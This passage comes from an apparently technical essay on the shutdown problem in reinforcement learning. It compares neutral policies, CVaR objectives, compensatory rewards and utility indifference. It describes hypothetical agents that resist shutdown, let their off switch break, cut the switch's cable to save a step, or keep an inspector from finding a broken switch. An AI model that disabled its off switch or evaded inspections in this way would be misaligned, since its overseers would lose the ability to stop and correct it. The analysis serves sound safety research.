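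They proved that any policy with the highest expected return in a meta-episode of at least two mini-episodes is as neutral and as useful as possible. A *neutral* policy chooses between mini-episode lengths at random, and a *useful* one collects the largest possible share of the coins available at each length. In their main grid, a mini-episode lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. The best policy presses it half the time, taking a coin worth 2 in short mini-episodes and one worth 3 in long ones. They trained agents in nine grids with REINFORCE, using 64 mini-episodes per meta-episode, and the agents learned to be useful and neutral. The agents didn't need many more mini-episodes to learn to collect coins effectively than agents trained with an ordinary reward. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) later got near-optimal results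 in gridworlds with deep reinforcement learning.

The proof of neutrality covers expected return, and the result holds only partly under CVaR. In the worst possible meta-episode, the agent chooses the same length every time. With two lengths and $n$ mini-episodes, even a perfectly neutral agent has a $2^{1-n}$ chance of producing one. At $\alpha = 0.05$ and $n = 5$, this chance is 6.25%, so these meta-episodes make up the entire worst 5% whatever the agent does. An agent that always presses the button then has the same CVaR as one that presses it half the time.

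With 64 mini-episodes, varying the length raises the CVaR, but only for an agent that already varies it enough. If the agent chooses one length at least 95.4% of the time, at least 5% of its meta-episodes contain only that length and the CVaR gradient is zero, which is another case of blindness to success. Starting with a risk level of 1 and lowering it gradually would probably help too.

Random rewards cause a different problem. Suppose that, after division by $m$, a short mini-episode always returns 1 and a long one returns 0 or 2 with equal probability. The means are equal, so a risk-neutral agent stays neutral. A CVaR agent has a reason to choose the short one more often, because long ones make the total less predictable. Dividing by each length's CVaR instead of its mean wouldn't help, because the long one's CVaR is 0 for any $\alpha$ up to 0.5, and we can't divide by 0.

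Neutrality is also controversial for risk-neutral agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that a neutral agent gives up too much. It would press the button only half the time, even if pressing let it collect a thousand times as many coins. Thornley and colleagues measure usefulness separately for each episode length, so their measure doesn't count this loss. They accept the loss because an agent that prefers longer episodes might resist shutdown. Hudson adds that a neutral agent treats even a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed.

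### A switch that nobody maintains

An agent that is indifferent to its off switch has no reason to keep the switch working. Arbital separates two design goals: the agent should not try to influence whether someone presses the switch, and it should want the switch to keep working. Compensation serves the first goal but undermines the second.

In the example with a compensation of 34, a proper shutdown was worth 10 and normal operation 44. Suppose the robot lets its brakes wear out, so that a shutdown would end in a crash worth −100. If the program recalculates the compensation, the compensation rises to 144 and the total is still 44, so the robot wouldn't give up even one point to repair the brakes. Thornley and colleagues make the same criticism of utility indifference, which makes the agent act as if shutdown were impossible.

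The correct compensatory reward for CVaR makes an interrupted episode look just like an uninterrupted one to the learner, so a crash at shutdown never reaches the tail. A more cautious objective doesn't help, because even a learner that considered only the worst possible outcome would ignore the crash. A team that adopted CVaR to prevent disasters would therefore have removed crashes at shutdown from the objective.

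Hudson's agent has a similar gap, because it chooses its ordinary actions as if it were going to refuse every interruption. If cutting the switch's cable saved it a step, it would do so and still receive the bonus for being willing to accept interruption. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect. He suggests the original goal should cover related requirements, such as keeping people well enough informed to know when to intervene and making sure shutdown does no harm. He also extends the method to penalise building other agents that lack the same property.

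The designer therefore has to reward maintenance separately, and a tail-focused objective can help here. Suppose an inspector checks the switch in 1% of episodes and deducts 10 points if it is broken, which puts those episodes among the worst. A risk-neutral robot would give up at most 0.1 points per episode to keep the switch working, while a CVaR robot with $\alpha = 0.05$ would give up to 2. But the CVaR robot would give up just as much to stop the inspector from checking a broken switch, so inspections help only if evading them is harder than maintaining the switch.
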